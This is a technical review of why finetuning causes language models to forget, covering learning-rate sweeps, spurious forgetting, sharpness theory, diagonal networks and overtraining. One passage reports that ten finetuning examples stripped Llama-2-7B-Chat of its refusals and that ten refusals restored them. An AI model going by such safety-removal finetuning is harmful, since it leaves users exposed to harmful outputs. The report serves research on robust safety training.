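Joshi and colleagues repeated their learning-rate sweep on Qwen2.5-14B, which has twice as many parameters as their main model. High rates still caused severe forgetting, and lower rates again gave about the same gains on the new task as high rates, with little or no forgetting. They conclude that limited capacity alone doesn't explain catastrophic forgetting.

The bar exam makes the best test, because it was the task on which even well-chosen SFT runs forgot a lot. The table compares the SFT and self-distillation (SDFT) runs with the best combined scores at both sizes, in per cent:

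| Model | Bar exam | Mathematics | Programming | Instructions | Average of nine older abilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, base | 49.7 | 72.3 | 60.1 | 73.3 | 61.9 |
| 7B, SFT | 73.0 | 52.9 | 45.4 | 50.4 | 51.9 |
| 7B, SDFT | 76.5 | 70.0 | 55.1 | 50.0 | 56.5 |
| 14B, base | 56.6 | 76.2 | 63.9 | 70.4 | 66.1 |
| 14B, SFT | 76.5 | 56.6 | 70.9 | 68.2 | 60.8 |
| 14B, SDFT | 81.3 | 72.2 | 71.6 | 63.7 | 63.2 |

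SFT lowered the mathematics score by 19 to 20 points in both models, so doubling the number of parameters did not reduce the forgetting. At both sizes, SDFT raised the bar exam score more than SFT did and lowered the mathematics score by only two to four points. Each network therefore had room for more law than SFT taught it, along with nearly all of its mathematics. The SFT and SDFT runs don't have equal losses, but SDFT both taught more and caused less forgetting, the opposite of what we would expect if the networks were short of capacity.

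The other columns fit the capacity explanation better. SFT lowered the 7B model's programming score by 15 points and its instruction-following score by 23. The 14B model's programming score improved, and its instruction-following score fell by only two points. The larger model may have had more room for these abilities. But it also gained slightly less on the bar exam, and its selected run used a learning rate of 4e-5, compared with 5e-5 for the smaller model, so size isn't the only difference.

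### Facts that came back

If finetuning had overwritten old information, a little retraining on other material shouldn't restore it. Zheng and colleagues tested this with invented people, each with six attributes such as a birthday and a university. They first pretrained a language model on statements about 100,000 people. They then finetuned it to answer questions about the same people, which taught it a format for facts it had learned in pretraining. Finally, they finetuned it on questions about 20,000 new people.

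Accuracy on questions about the original people fell from nearly 100% to about 10% within the first 150 steps of the final stage. To find out whether the model had lost the facts, Zheng and colleagues retrained checkpoints from this stage, each for one epoch, on questions about half of the original people, then tested them on the other half. The retraining data contained nothing about the people in the test, and those people's attributes were random, so a model that had lost the facts would have scored close to zero.

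Models retrained from checkpoints in the first 150 steps scored nearly 100%, and those retrained from the end of the stage still scored 96%. The model had therefore kept almost all the facts even while it was failing nine questions in ten. The recovery test was also stricter, because it required the whole answer to be correct, whereas the original curve was based on the first token alone. Zheng and colleagues call this spurious forgetting. They attribute it to a loss of "task alignment", their term for the ability to apply existing knowledge to a particular task.

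The network had enough capacity for both tasks, so the collapse must have another cause. When training on the new people also included half of the old questions, the network kept 81% accuracy on the old task and answered 99.9% of the new questions correctly. Ordinary finetuning reached the same accuracy on the new questions but left only 11% on the old ones, so it didn't find a solution that used the available capacity.

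A low learning rate didn't prevent the collapse either. The finetuning rate started at 5e-6, so in 150 steps no parameter could have moved much more than 0.00075. Zheng and colleagues found that the two sets of questions pulled the parameters in opposite directions at the start of the final stage. If every step towards the new task also damages the old one, smaller steps may only delay the damage. The experiment suggests that a low rate can't be relied on to prevent forgetting, at least when a new task closely resembles an old one.

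Zheng and colleagues also measured the directions in which the weights moved. They found that the first 150 steps of training on the new people changed the weights in nearly the same space as the earlier question training, and concluded that these steps undid that training. But the question training had moved most of the weights in nearly the same space as pretraining. The directions alone therefore can't show whether the early steps damaged the question format or the facts, so the recovery test is much better evidence.

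### Refusals and other natural abilities

Zheng and colleagues found similarly quick recoveries in released models. They finetuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on ten examples that turned it into an absolutely obedient assistant, and its rate of safe responses to harmful requests fell from 100% to zero. They then trained it on ten harmful requests paired with the original model's refusals. After ten epochs, the rate was back to about 99%.

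Ten refusals can't cover every kind of harmful request, so the model must have relied on something it had learned earlier. This is weaker evidence than the biographies because a model can learn a general rule from ten examples. A model that had learned to refuse everything would also score close to 100%. To show that the original ability had returned, the retrained model would also have to answer harmless requests that resemble harmful ones.

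In another experiment, Llama-3-8B-Instruct learned eight tasks in turn, including programming and mathematics. Its accuracy on an earlier task sometimes fell to zero and then recovered while the model trained on a different task. The later data didn't teach the earlier task, so the model had probably kept much of what it needed, though some of the recovery could be new learning because natural tasks share knowledge and answer formats. The invented biographies exclude this possibility because one person's birthday can't be inferred from another's.

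### Written answers and multiple choice

If finetuning mainly damages a model's ability to use what it knows, scores should fall more on tests that require a full written answer than on multiple-choice tests. Joshi and colleagues found this pattern in Qwen2.5-7B. At the highest learning rate, scores fell by 20 to 49 points on tests with written answers, depending on the task and the training method, but by only 3 to 8 points on multiple-choice tests.

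However, the two groups test different abilities. The written tests cover mathematics, programming, instruction following and refusals, while the multiple-choice tests cover general knowledge, common sense, factual accuracy and working out what a pronoun refers to. Finetuning might really destroy mathematical skill and leave general knowledge intact. Joshi and colleagues suggest testing the same abilities in both formats to help separate lost knowledge from difficulty in expressing it.

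Small changes in a model also have larger effects on long answers. Suppose a program is 200 tokens long and any wrong token ruins it. If the model gets each token wrong 0.1% of the time, it writes a correct program 82% of the time. If the error rate rises to 0.5%, it succeeds only 37% of the time. On a question that needs a single choice, the same change would lower accuracy by less than half a percentage point. Slight damage throughout the network can therefore cause a large drop on tests with long answers, even if the model hasn't lost knowledge or stopped using the right format.

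Guessing also narrows the gap. The pronoun test has two options per question, so random answers would score about 50%. Qwen2.5-7B started at 71%, so falling to chance would lower its score by only 21 points. Guessing can't explain the whole gap, though, because the multiple-choice scores stayed well above chance.

### What recovery proves about erasure

A successful recovery proves that the information was still in the network only if the retraining couldn't have supplied it. The biography experiment meets this condition, and it shows that about 96% of the tested facts survived. At most the remaining 4% could have been lost to a shortage of space, and a longer recovery stage might have brought some of those back too.

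The model had learned these facts until it could answer almost every question about them. Facts that a model has seen only a few times may be less durable. In the experiment of Tan and colleagues, a model that saw a random eight-digit number three times stored only 4.5 of the number's 26.4 bits, compared with 23.8 bits after seeing it 48 times. A recovery test on rare facts could therefore show much more real loss.

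A failed recovery would be just as hard to interpret, because the information might be gone, or the retraining might have been too short or used the wrong examples. Whether the information is gone matters to a developer mainly when choosing a remedy. A model that has stopped refusing harmful requests is unsafe even if it can still recognise them, but a few examples may be enough to repair it. If the knowledge is gone, the developer has to teach it again or go back to an earlier checkpoint.

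## Mathematical accounts of why smaller steps forget less

If the learning rate changes how much a network forgets at equal finetuning loss, large and small steps must lead to different solutions. Rofin and colleagues argue that a large step changes a model's features more for each unit of loss it removes. Lin and colleagues prove an upper bound on forgetting that falls as the steps get smaller. In both accounts, some forgetting doesn't depend on step size, which fits Marek and colleagues' observation that forgetting levels off at very low learning rates.

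### Sharpness and the stability limit

Take a single parameter $x$ with loss $\kappa x^2/2$, which is lowest at zero. The number $\kappa$ is the curvature. The gradient is $\kappa x$, so one step of plain gradient descent gives

$$x_{t+1} = x_t - \eta\kappa x_t = (1-\eta\kappa)\,x_t$$

The parameter approaches zero only if $1-\eta\kappa$ lies between −1 and 1, which requires $\eta < 2/\kappa$. For a curvature of 10, the learning rate must be below 0.2. At a learning rate of 0.05, each step halves $x$. At 0.15, each step moves $x$ past the minimum to a point half as far away on the other side. At 0.25, that point is 1.5 times as far away, and the loss grows with every step.

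A network's loss curves by different amounts in different directions. The Hessian, the matrix of the loss's second derivatives, describes these curvatures, and its largest eigenvalue is called the sharpness. Near a minimum, the direction with the most curvature becomes unstable first as the learning rate rises, so plain gradient descent is stable only at learning rates below 2 divided by the sharpness. Equivalently, training at a learning rate $\eta$ can settle only where the sharpness is below $2/\eta$.

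Networks often train at this limit. *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability* (2021) reports that when each step used the whole training set, the sharpness rose until it reached about $2/\eta$ and then stayed there. The loss went up and down from step to step but kept falling over longer periods.

The formula doesn't carry over directly to language models. Adam rescales the gradient of each parameter, which changes the limit, and Rofin and colleagues acknowledge that there is no definitive proof that language models follow the same pattern. The limit is still useful for judging whether a learning rate is small, because the same rate can be small for a flat model and large for a sharp one.

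### A linear model doesn't show the effect

Suppose a model's prediction is a weighted sum of its inputs, $w \cdot x$, and the model has more weights than training examples. Many settings of the weights then fit the data perfectly. For squared error, the gradient from one example is $r\,x$, where $r$ is the prediction minus the target, so every update is a combination of training inputs, whatever the learning rate.

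Such updates can reach only one perfect solution. If they could reach two, the difference between the two solutions would be a combination of the training inputs and also at right angles to every one of those inputs, so it would be zero. Every run that converges from the same starting point must therefore end at that solution.

For example, take two weights that start at $(1, 0)$, and one training example with input $(1, 1)$ and target 2. Both weights always receive the same update, so their difference stays at 1 and training ends at $(1.5, 0.5)$. The sharpness is 2, so the stability limit is 1. A learning rate of 0.5 reaches the end point in one step, 0.1 removes a fifth of the remaining error at each step, and 0.9 overshoots back and forth, but all three end at the same point.

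This model can still forget an old task that used only the first weight, because that weight has moved from 1 to 1.5. A lower rate wouldn't help, because the weight moves by the same amount at every stable rate. The same is true of stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which computes each step from a small random batch, as Even, Pesme and colleagues (2023) point out in *(S)GD over Diagonal Linear Networks*. Adam is an exception, because it rescales each weight's gradient separately, so its updates need not be combinations of the inputs.

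### Two weights multiplied together

Networks differ from this model in that they multiply weights from successive layers. The smallest example has two weights, $u$ and $v$, and trains their product to equal 1. With the error $r = uv - 1$ and the loss $r^2/2$, the gradient is $rv$ for $u$ and $ru$ for $v$. One step gives

$$u' = u - \eta r v, \qquad v' = v - \eta r u$$

Squaring both and subtracting makes the middle terms, $-2\eta r uv$, cancel:

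$$u'^2 - v'^2 = u^2 - v^2 + \eta^2 r^2 (v^2 - u^2) = (1 - \eta^2 r^2)(u^2 - v^2)$$

$u^2 - v^2$ measures how unequal the two weights are. The task doesn't depend on it, since $2 \times 0.5$ and $1 \times 1$ fit equally well. It is left over from the starting point, like a language model's knowledge of history when the model learns to calculate medical scores. Each step shrinks it by a factor that depends on the square of the learning rate.

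Now start from $u = 2$ and $v = 0.1$, where the product is 0.2 and the error is −0.8. At a rate of 0.4, the first step moves $u$ to 2.032 and $v$ to 0.74. The product overshoots to 1.50, then goes to 0.62 and 1.19 before settling at 1. At 0.05, the product rises smoothly. The runs end at different solutions:

| Learning rate | Final $u$ | Final $v$ | Final $u^2 - v^2$ | Lost since the start (3.99) |
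|---|---|---|---|---|
| Infinitely small | 2.056 | 0.486 | 3.990 | 0% |
| 0.05 | 2.052 | 0.487 | 3.973 | 0.4% |
| 0.4 | 1.899 | 0.527 | 3.329 | 17% |

The first step at a learning rate of 0.4 removes 10.2% of the inequality, because $(0.4 \times 0.8)^2 = 0.102$. The first step at 0.05 removes 0.16%, and eight such steps, whose learning rates add up to 0.4, would remove at most 1.3%. In general, each step removes an amount proportional to $\eta^2$, and the number of steps is roughly proportional to $1/\eta$, so at low rates the total removed is roughly proportional to $\eta$.

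Neither run was unstable. Wang, Chen and colleagues show in *Large Learning Rate Tames Homogeneity* (2021) that the sharpness at a solution of this problem is $u^2 + v^2$. At the solution that infinitely small steps reach, the sharpness is 4.46, which gives a stability limit of 0.448. The run with a learning rate of 0.4 could therefore have settled there, but it ended at a different solution.

Above the stability limit, training can erase almost all trace of the starting point. Wang and colleagues replaced the two weights with two vectors of ten weights each, with starting lengths of 18 and 0.09. Training still converged at a learning rate of 0.0122, about twice the initial limit, and the distance between the vectors fell from 18.0 to 0.015. They present this evening out as a benefit, because unequal weights give sharp solutions and many researchers believe that flat solutions work better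 on new data. In a pretrained model, the same effect could erase something useful from pretraining.

At any point in training, we can calculate how sharp the final solution would be if all later steps were infinitely small. In the run at 0.4, this sharpness falls from 4.46 to 3.88. Kreisler, Nacson and colleagues (2023), in *Gradient Descent Monotonically Decreases the Sharpness of Gradient Flow Solutions*, prove that it keeps falling during training in networks that, like this one, multiply single weights. They also observed the decrease in practical network architectures.

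### Diagonal networks

A diagonal linear network uses one such pair of weights for each input feature. Its prediction is $\sum_i u_i v_i x_i$, so feature $i$ has weight $u_i v_i$. Rofin and colleagues used a network with 100 features as a small model of finetuning. The pretrained network used features 23 to 66 and the new task needed features 0 to 45, so features 46 to 66 were useful only for the old task.

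The training set had fewer examples than features, so many solutions fitted the new data. Each run started from the pretrained weights and used small random batches until the training loss was nearly zero. At high learning rates, the network lost much of its weight on the features that only the old task used, while at low rates it stayed closer to the pretrained weights. All the runs reached almost the same loss, so the experiment compares learning rates at roughly equal loss in a network with more capacity than the new data required.

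Random batches help explain why features that the new task doesn't need fade away. Even if the average gradient on such a feature is zero, each batch pushes its weight up or down by chance. Suppose that $u = v = 1$ and that the gradient with respect to the product $uv$ is first +1 and then −1. At a learning rate of 0.4, both weights go from 1 to 0.6 and then to 0.84, so their product falls to 0.71. Sixteen alternating steps at 0.05, which add up to the same total learning rate, leave the product at 0.96. In a linear model, each pair of opposite pushes would cancel exactly.

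In this experiment, though, forgetting helped on the new task. The correct answers for that task don't depend on features 46 to 66, so any weight left on them adds errors on new inputs. The low-rate network kept its old features partly because there were too few examples to establish that they were irrelevant. A developer who finetunes a language model wants to keep such features because other tasks need them, but the experiment suggests that keeping them can make the model somewhat worse at the new task.

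### The lazy and rich regimes

Rofin and colleagues interpret the result through two regimes of learning. In the lazy regime, a network's features hardly change during training, and it behaves like a linear model built on its initial features. In the rich regime, the features adapt to the data. Woodworth, Gunasekar and colleagues (2020) showed in *Kernel and Rich Regimes in Overparametrized Models* that the size of the initial weights can determine which regime a network is in.

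When a diagonal network's predictions start at zero and it is trained with infinitely small steps, the solution it finds depends on the size of its initial weights. Large initial weights lead to the lazy regime, in which the network finds the solution with the smallest sum of squares. Small initial weights lead to the rich regime, in which it finds the solution with the smallest sum of absolute values. For example, suppose the weights on two features must satisfy $\beta_1 + 2\beta_2 = 2$. The lazy solution is $(0.4, 0.8)$, which uses both features, and the rich solution is $(0, 1)$, which uses only the second.

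Even and colleagues extended this to steps of ordinary size. They proved that, apart from a small correction, a diagonal network trained with large steps ends where infinitely small steps would have led from smaller initial weights. If $\alpha_i$ is the initial scale for feature $i$ and $g_{k,i}$ is the gradient with respect to its product at step $k$, the effective scale is

$$\alpha_{\text{eff},i}^2 = \alpha_i^2 \prod_k \left|1 - \eta^2 g_{k,i}^2\right|$$

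This is the same factor as in the two-weight example, where $g$ was the error $r$. Large steps shrink the effective scale, which pushes the network towards the rich regime, where it drops unneeded features.

Which features shrink most depends on how the gradients are computed. Even and colleagues found that using the whole dataset for each step concentrated the shrinkage on the features the task needed, and large steps made the right ones harder to find. Using single examples spread the shrinkage evenly over all the features, and large steps helped. Finetuning uses small batches, so it is probably closer to the single-example case.

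The theory also predicts an effect of batch size that the experiments of Joshi and colleagues don't support. For SGD on random inputs, Even and colleagues find that the overall shrinkage depends on the learning rate divided by the batch size. In the tool-use experiment, the run with the lower learning rate also had smaller batches, so this ratio was only 20% lower, yet most of the forgetting disappeared. This may be because language models are usually finetuned with Adam, which responds to noisy gradients differently from SGD. Either way, developers can't use the formula to set the learning rate and batch size together.

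It is also still a hypothesis that low-rate finetuning of language models is lazy. Rofin and colleagues support it by showing that features drifted less at low rates, but they drifted to some extent at every rate. A more direct test would compare the finetuned model with a linear approximation of the base model trained on the same data. Even if training were lazy, the model could still forget, as the linear example shows. This may be why a low rate didn't preserve the old answers in Zheng and colleagues' experiment with invented biographies.

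### The cost of each step in feature drift

The toy models show that large steps can erase old features, but not that this happens in a language model. Rofin and colleagues therefore looked at individual finetuning steps in OLMo 1 and OLMo 2. For each of the first 100 steps, they tested points along the straight line between the parameters before and after the update, which shows what a shorter step would have done.

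At each point, they measured the finetuning loss and the mean principal angle, their measure of feature drift. The angle grew roughly in proportion to step length. The loss curve was convex on average, falling quickly at first and then flattening. The last part of a step therefore caused about as much drift as the first part but reduced the loss less.

A second-order approximation shows where the flattening comes from. For a step of plain gradient descent with gradient $g$ and Hessian $H$, the reduction in loss is about

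$$\ell(0) - \ell(\eta) \approx \eta\,\|g\|^2\left(1 - \frac{\eta\kappa}{2}\right), \qquad \kappa = \frac{g^\top H g}{\|g\|^2}$$

Here $\kappa$ is the curvature in the direction of the step, which can't exceed the sharpness. If the drift is proportional to $\eta$, the drift per unit of loss removed is proportional to $1/(1 - \eta\kappa/2)$. This ratio rises slowly at first as $\eta$ increases and becomes infinite at $\eta = 2/\kappa$, where the step no longer reduces the loss.

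In the simplest units, a step of size $a$ causes drift $a$ and reduces the loss by $a - a^2/2$:

- A step of 0.2 reduces the loss by 0.18, which costs 1.11 units of drift per unit of loss.
- A step of 1 reduces the loss by 0.5, which costs 2.0 units of drift per unit of loss.

At these rates, reducing the loss by 0.9 would cause 1.0 unit of drift with the small steps and 1.8 with the large ones. A step of 1 reduces the loss most in a single update, so a developer who wants the fastest training would choose it. Steps smaller than 0.2 would reduce drift only slightly more, since even infinitely small steps cause 1.0 unit of drift per unit of loss reduction.

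The formula depends only on the product of learning rate and curvature, so doubling the curvature should have the same effect as doubling the rate. Consistent with this, Rofin and colleagues found that at a fixed rate, finetuning from later pretraining checkpoints, which had higher curvature, caused more forgetting.

This argument has a gap, because one step may undo the drift from the one before. In the linear example with two weights, the loss is convex along each step and the distance moved is proportional to the learning rate, so both of the argument's conditions are met. The weights travel nine times as far at a rate of 0.9 as at 0.1 because they keep overshooting, but both runs end at exactly the same point.

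So per-step measurements alone can't show that a high-rate run ends further from the base model. In the equal-loss comparisons, the angle between the base model and the finetuned model was larger at higher rates after thousands of steps, so later steps did not undo the extra drift in these models. The per-step measurements don't explain why, but the two-weight example gives a plausible reason, which is that steps in opposite directions don't cancel when weights multiply each other.

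### An upper bound on forgetting

Lin and colleagues work with the model's probabilities rather than its parameters. Let $P_1$ be the distribution of old text and $P_2$ the distribution of the finetuning answers. Let $\Delta L(P)$ be the change in the model's average loss on text from $P$, so forgetting means that $\Delta L(P_1)$ is positive. They aim to limit $\Delta L(P_1)$ for a fixed improvement $\Delta_\star$ on the new task.

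They approximate each finetuning step by exponential tilting, which mixes the model's current probabilities $q$ with the target probabilities $p$:

$$q_{\text{new}}(a) = \frac{q(a)^{1-\lambda}\, p(a)^{\lambda}}{\sum_b q(b)^{1-\lambda}\, p(b)^{\lambda}}$$

The weight $\lambda$, between 0 and 1, is the size of the step. At 0 the model doesn't change, and at 1 it reaches the target in one step. Suppose the model gives two possible tokens probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and the target probabilities are 0.1 and 0.9. A step with $\lambda = 0.1$ raises the second token's probability from 0.10 to about 0.15. A lower learning rate generally means a smaller $\lambda$.

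The next step is to find out how one such update changes the loss. Let $f(a) = \log p(a) - \log q(a)$, which is large and positive for tokens that the model underrates. Taking logarithms of the tilting formula and expanding for small $\lambda$ gives, for any text distribution $P$,

$$\Delta L(P) = -\lambda\big(\mathbb{E}_P[f] - \mathbb{E}_q[f]\big) + \frac{\lambda^2}{2}\,\text{Var}_q(f) + O(\lambda^3)$$

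The first term is the direct effect of moving towards the target. It lowers the loss on the new answers but may raise it on old text. The second term comes from rescaling the probabilities to add up to one. It is never negative, so it raises the loss on both the new answers and old text, and it grows with the square of the step.

Lin and colleagues then bound both terms and add them up over $T$ steps. Write $\Lambda$ for the sum of the step sizes and $S$ for the sum of their squares:

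$$\Delta L(P_2) \le -\mu\Lambda + C_2 S, \qquad \Delta L(P_1) \le A\Lambda + C_1 S$$

The constant $\mu$ is the smallest KL divergence between the model and the new data during the run. $A$ is larger when the model fits the old text badly or when the new answers require large corrections. $C_1$ and $C_2$ bound the second-order effects.

For a given $\Lambda$, the sum of squares is smallest when all the steps are equal, in which case $S = \Lambda^2/T$. Ten steps of 0.1 and a hundred steps of 0.01 both have $\Lambda = 1$, but $S$ is 0.1 for the first and 0.01 for the second. To guarantee an improvement of $\Delta_\star$, the steps must satisfy $\mu\Lambda - C_2\Lambda^2/T = \Delta_\star$. Solving this for $\Lambda$ and substituting it into the bound on old text gives

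$$\Delta L(P_1) \le \frac{A\Delta_\star}{\mu} + \left(\frac{A C_2}{\mu^3} + \frac{C_1}{\mu^2}\right)\frac{\Delta_\star^2}{T} + O\!\left(\frac{1}{T^2}\right)$$

The second term shrinks as $1/T$, so it favours many small steps. The first is a floor that remains however small the steps become. With invented values of $A = 0.1$ and 1 for the other constants and for $\Delta_\star$, the bound works out as follows:

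| Steps $T$ | Size of each step $\lambda$ | Bound on forgetting | Part above the floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.113 | 0.240 | 0.140 |
| 100 | 0.0101 | 0.111 | 0.011 |
| 1,000 | 0.0010 | 0.101 | 0.001 |

Going from 10 steps to 100 more than halves the bound, while going from 100 to 1,000 barely changes it. The bound levels off at a floor proportional to $\Delta_\star$, so teaching the model twice as much doubles the floor. The floor doesn't depend on capacity, because network size doesn't appear in the derivation.

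### How much the bound explains

The theorem gives an upper bound on forgetting but no lower bound. In the example, runs of 10 and 1,000 steps could both raise the old loss by 0.05 without violating their bounds. The floor is only the lowest value the bound can take, so a real model may forget less than that or even improve on old text. The theorem therefore proves a tighter bound for small steps, but it doesn't prove that large steps cause more forgetting.

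The $1/T$ term may well also be too small to explain the experiments. The MedCalc runs lasted about 12,600 steps, so with the invented constants the term would be 0.00009, less than a thousandth of the floor. For step size to matter much in runs of this length, the constants in the $1/T$ term would have to be thousands of times larger than those in the floor. That is possible if the model fits the old text almost perfectly, since $A$ is then close to zero, but the theorem doesn't establish it.

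The proof treats $A$ and $\mu$ as fixed, although both depend on the path that training takes. $A$ includes the largest mismatch between the model and the old text at any point before the last step. If the model forgets a lot along the way, that mismatch grows, so the bound depends partly on the forgetting it is supposed to limit. $\mu$ could also differ between runs. If it were 0.5 in the 1,000-step run, that run's floor would be 0.2, and it would lose most of its advantage over the 10-step run. The bound decreases with $T$ only if $A$ and $\mu$ don't get worse as $T$ grows.

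Lin and colleagues say that exponential tilting is a stand-in for SFT, and they prove that it matches a small finetuning step to first order. The error is second order, like the $\lambda^2$ terms that favour small steps, so it could change the size of their advantage.

A more basic difficulty is that real finetuning changes shared parameters, so training on medical notes can alter what a model writes about programming. Forgetting consists of this spillover. The proof assumes that an update exists that makes the desired changes with little spillover, but it doesn't show that gradient descent would find that update. The diagonal network has actual parameters and a training rule, so its forgetting follows from training instead of being assumed, but it is much simpler than a language model.

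### Hard tokens and the largest safe step

The second theorem concerns hard tokens, the low-probability tokens in the target answers. Lin and colleagues assume that hard tokens are few but need much larger corrections than the rest. Their measurements on MedCalc support the first assumption. In six models, the median probability of a target token was close to 1 before finetuning, even though the models did badly on the task. One hard token was the number in a conversion factor between drug doses, which probably appears rarely in pretraining text.

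Suppose that a developer will accept a rise of at most $\varepsilon$ in the loss on old text. With $T$ equal steps, the bound on old text guarantees this as long as

$$T\left(H V_s \lambda + C_1 \lambda^2\right) \le \varepsilon$$

$H$ measures the mismatch with the old text, and $V_s$ limits the typical size of the corrections in answers with $s$ hard tokens on average. If each hard token needs a correction of up to $M_h$ and the other tokens need almost none, $V_s$ is about $M_h\sqrt{s}$. For long runs, the largest safe step is then

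$$\lambda_{\max} \approx \frac{\varepsilon}{H M_h \sqrt{s}\; T}$$

Answers with 25 times fewer hard tokens would therefore allow steps five times as large. Lin and colleagues use this result to explain why training on bare ESCI labels tolerated a higher learning rate than training on worked reasoning. Hard tokens also affect the bound in the first theorem, because its constants grow with the corrections these tokens need. That observation led Lin and colleagues to a finetuning method that gives hard tokens less weight.

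However, the square root of $s$ comes from a loose step in the proof. The bound on the corrections first contains $s/m$, the fraction of the answer's $m$ tokens that are hard. The proof then replaces this fraction with $s$, the number of hard tokens. This is valid because $s$ is never smaller than $s/m$, but it makes long answers look riskier.

The two versions can lead to opposite conclusions. Suppose a reasoning answer has 15 hard tokens out of 300 and a label has one hard token out of five. The safe step for labels is then 3.9 times as large as for reasoning if the theorem uses the number of hard tokens, but only half as large if it uses their fractions, 5% and 20%. The tighter version of the theorem may therefore predict that labels are less safe, contrary to what happened on ESCI. An experiment could separate the effect of hard tokens from that of answer length by training on reasoning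 answers of equal length with different numbers of hard tokens and finding the highest safe learning rate for each.

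## Evidence from pretraining checkpoints

Longer pretraining improves a base model but sometimes makes it worse after finetuning. Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) named this effect catastrophic overtraining in *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*. Both explanations of forgetting predict it, because a longer run uses up more of a network's capacity and, under the usual schedules, also lowers the learning rate, which makes the model sharper and easier to damage. Experiments that change how a model is pretrained suggest that sharpness mattered much more than capacity in a network trained on 3,200 tokens per parameter. Tiny networks trained on far more text per parameter probably do run short of capacity.

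### Later checkpoints of OLMo-1B

The Allen Institute for AI published checkpoints from throughout OLMo-1B's pretraining. Springer and colleagues took six of them, pretrained on between 41 billion and 3.1 trillion tokens, and finetuned each on the Anthropic-HH conversations. For each checkpoint, they tried seven learning rates from 1e-6 to 2e-4 and kept the model that did best on AlpacaEval, in which a larger model judges whether the answers are better than a reference model's.

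Before finetuning, later checkpoints did better on every benchmark. After finetuning, the checkpoint trained on about 3 trillion tokens did up to 3% worse on AlpacaEval than the one trained on 2.3 trillion, and about 2% worse on ARC's science questions. Overall, it did about as well as the checkpoint trained on 1.5 trillion tokens, so finetuning had cancelled the benefit of the second half of pretraining.

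These losses are much smaller than the drops of 20 points or more in some learning-rate sweeps, and they don't appear on every task. When Springer and colleagues finetuned the same checkpoints to answer questions about images, scores on image tasks kept rising with longer pretraining. The later checkpoints forgot more of their text abilities, but they ended up worse than earlier ones only on some benchmarks, such as PIQA. Springer and colleagues also chose each learning rate solely by the score on the new task, a rule that Joshi and colleagues criticise, so a lower rate might have avoided some of the loss.

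### How the finetuning rate changes the result

OLMo-1B's learning rate fell during pretraining, so a later checkpoint had been trained both on more text and at a lower rate. To separate the two effects, Springer and colleagues pretrained networks with 15, 30 and 90 million parameters on between 4 and 128 billion tokens. In every run, the learning rate started from a peak of 3e-4 and decayed to zero.

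They then finetuned these networks at many learning rates and measured perplexity on the pretraining text. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss per token, so lower is better. At any fixed learning rate, finetuning raised perplexity more in networks that had been pretrained for longer. This increase outgrew the benefit of the extra pretraining sooner at high learning rates than at low ones, and at the lowest rates it might not do so within the pretraining lengths they tried.

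A developer would tune the finetuning rate for each base model, so Springer and colleagues also picked for each model the rate that worked best on the new task. Long pretraining still eventually worsened perplexity on old text for four of the six tasks in their main set, including mathematics and Python code. On two classification tasks, it eventually worsened even the new-task result. Whether overtraining appears depends on how quickly the best finetuning rate falls as pretraining gets longer. A rate below the best one can delay the damage, but the model learns less of the new task.

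The controlled runs all end at the same learning rate, but the longer runs spend more steps at low rates. The run on 128 billion tokens takes 32 times as many steps as the run on 4 billion, so it spends about 32 times as many steps near the end of the decay. If sharpness rises gradually once the rate is low, the longer run has more time to become sharp. The experiment therefore can't show that the amount of text alone makes a model fragile.

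### Random noise instead of finetuning

Springer and colleagues also added random Gaussian noise to the weights of the 30-million-parameter networks instead of finetuning them. They scaled the noise to the typical size of each layer's weights before pretraining. The same amount of noise raised perplexity more in networks that had been pretrained for longer. With enough noise, perplexity first fell as pretraining got longer and then rose, as it did after finetuning.

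Noise contains nothing for a network to store, so the damage can't come from new information displacing old information. This counts against the simplest version of the capacity explanation. But a nearly full network might pack its knowledge more tightly into its weights, so a random change would destroy more of it.

A small linear model shows that fragility can also grow without any shortage of space. It multiplies two $d \times d$ weight matrices and learns a target matrix one feature at a time, starting with the strongest. Now add independent noise with variance $\gamma^2$ to every weight. In an idealised version of the model, learning a feature of strength $\sigma$ changes the expected squared error by

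$$-\sigma^2 + 2d\gamma^2\sigma$$

The first term is the improvement from learning the feature. The second is the error added by noise, which increases because a stronger feature needs larger weights, and each layer's weights amplify the noise in the other layer. If $d = 100$ and $\gamma = 0.05$, then $2d\gamma^2 = 0.5$. A feature of strength 2 lowers the error by 4 and adds 1 through noise, for a net reduction of 3. A feature of strength 0.3 lowers the error by 0.09 but adds 0.15, so the noisy model would have been better without it.

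A feature of a given strength adds the same damage whether the network learns it first or last. The model eventually gets worse because the later features are too weak to make up for the fragility they add, not because it has run out of capacity.

### Models whose learning rate stayed constant

Rofin and colleagues tried to separate the effect of the amount of pretraining from that of the learning rate, using two released models, SmolLM3 3B and Apertus 8B. Both used a warmup–stable–decay schedule, which keeps the learning rate constant for most of pretraining and lowers it only near the end. Fragility should grow throughout pretraining if it depends on the amount of text, but mainly during the decay if it depends on the learning rate.

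The largest eigenvalue of the Hessian is too expensive to compute for models of this size. Rofin and colleagues therefore estimated sharpness by how much a little noise changes the model's predictions:

$$\hat{S}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x,\,\epsilon}\Big[D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi_{\theta+\epsilon}(x)\,\|\,\pi_\theta(x)\big)\Big], \qquad \epsilon \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 I)$$

Here $x$ is a passage from the Pile, a public collection of text, and $\epsilon$ is independent noise added to every parameter, with a standard deviation of 0.00001. The estimate used about 4,000 passages and averaged over ten draws of noise for each batch. In a 14-million-parameter model, which is small enough to compute the true sharpness, the estimate and the true value rose and fell together during pretraining.

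The estimate depends on the scale of the weights as well as on the shape of the loss. If a later step normalises a layer's output, multiplying that layer's weights by ten leaves the predictions unchanged, but adding the same noise to the weights then changes the predictions less. This is a smaller problem when comparing nearby checkpoints of one model than when comparing different models.

In both SmolLM3 and Apertus, sharpness stayed steady while the pretraining learning rate was constant and rose steeply once the rate began to fall. Rofin and colleagues finetuned SmolLM3 checkpoints for 500 steps each. At high finetuning learning rates, forgetting increased suddenly in checkpoints from the start of the pretraining rate's decay. Feature drift stayed constant across checkpoints until the decay, then rose sharply in all four layers they plotted.

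This timing is hard to explain if the network fills up gradually. But Rofin and colleagues accept that their evidence doesn't prove causation. The decay comes at the end of the run, and developers often change the training data at about the same time. The finetuning runs were also matched by length rather than by loss, so some checkpoints may have learned more of the new task than others.

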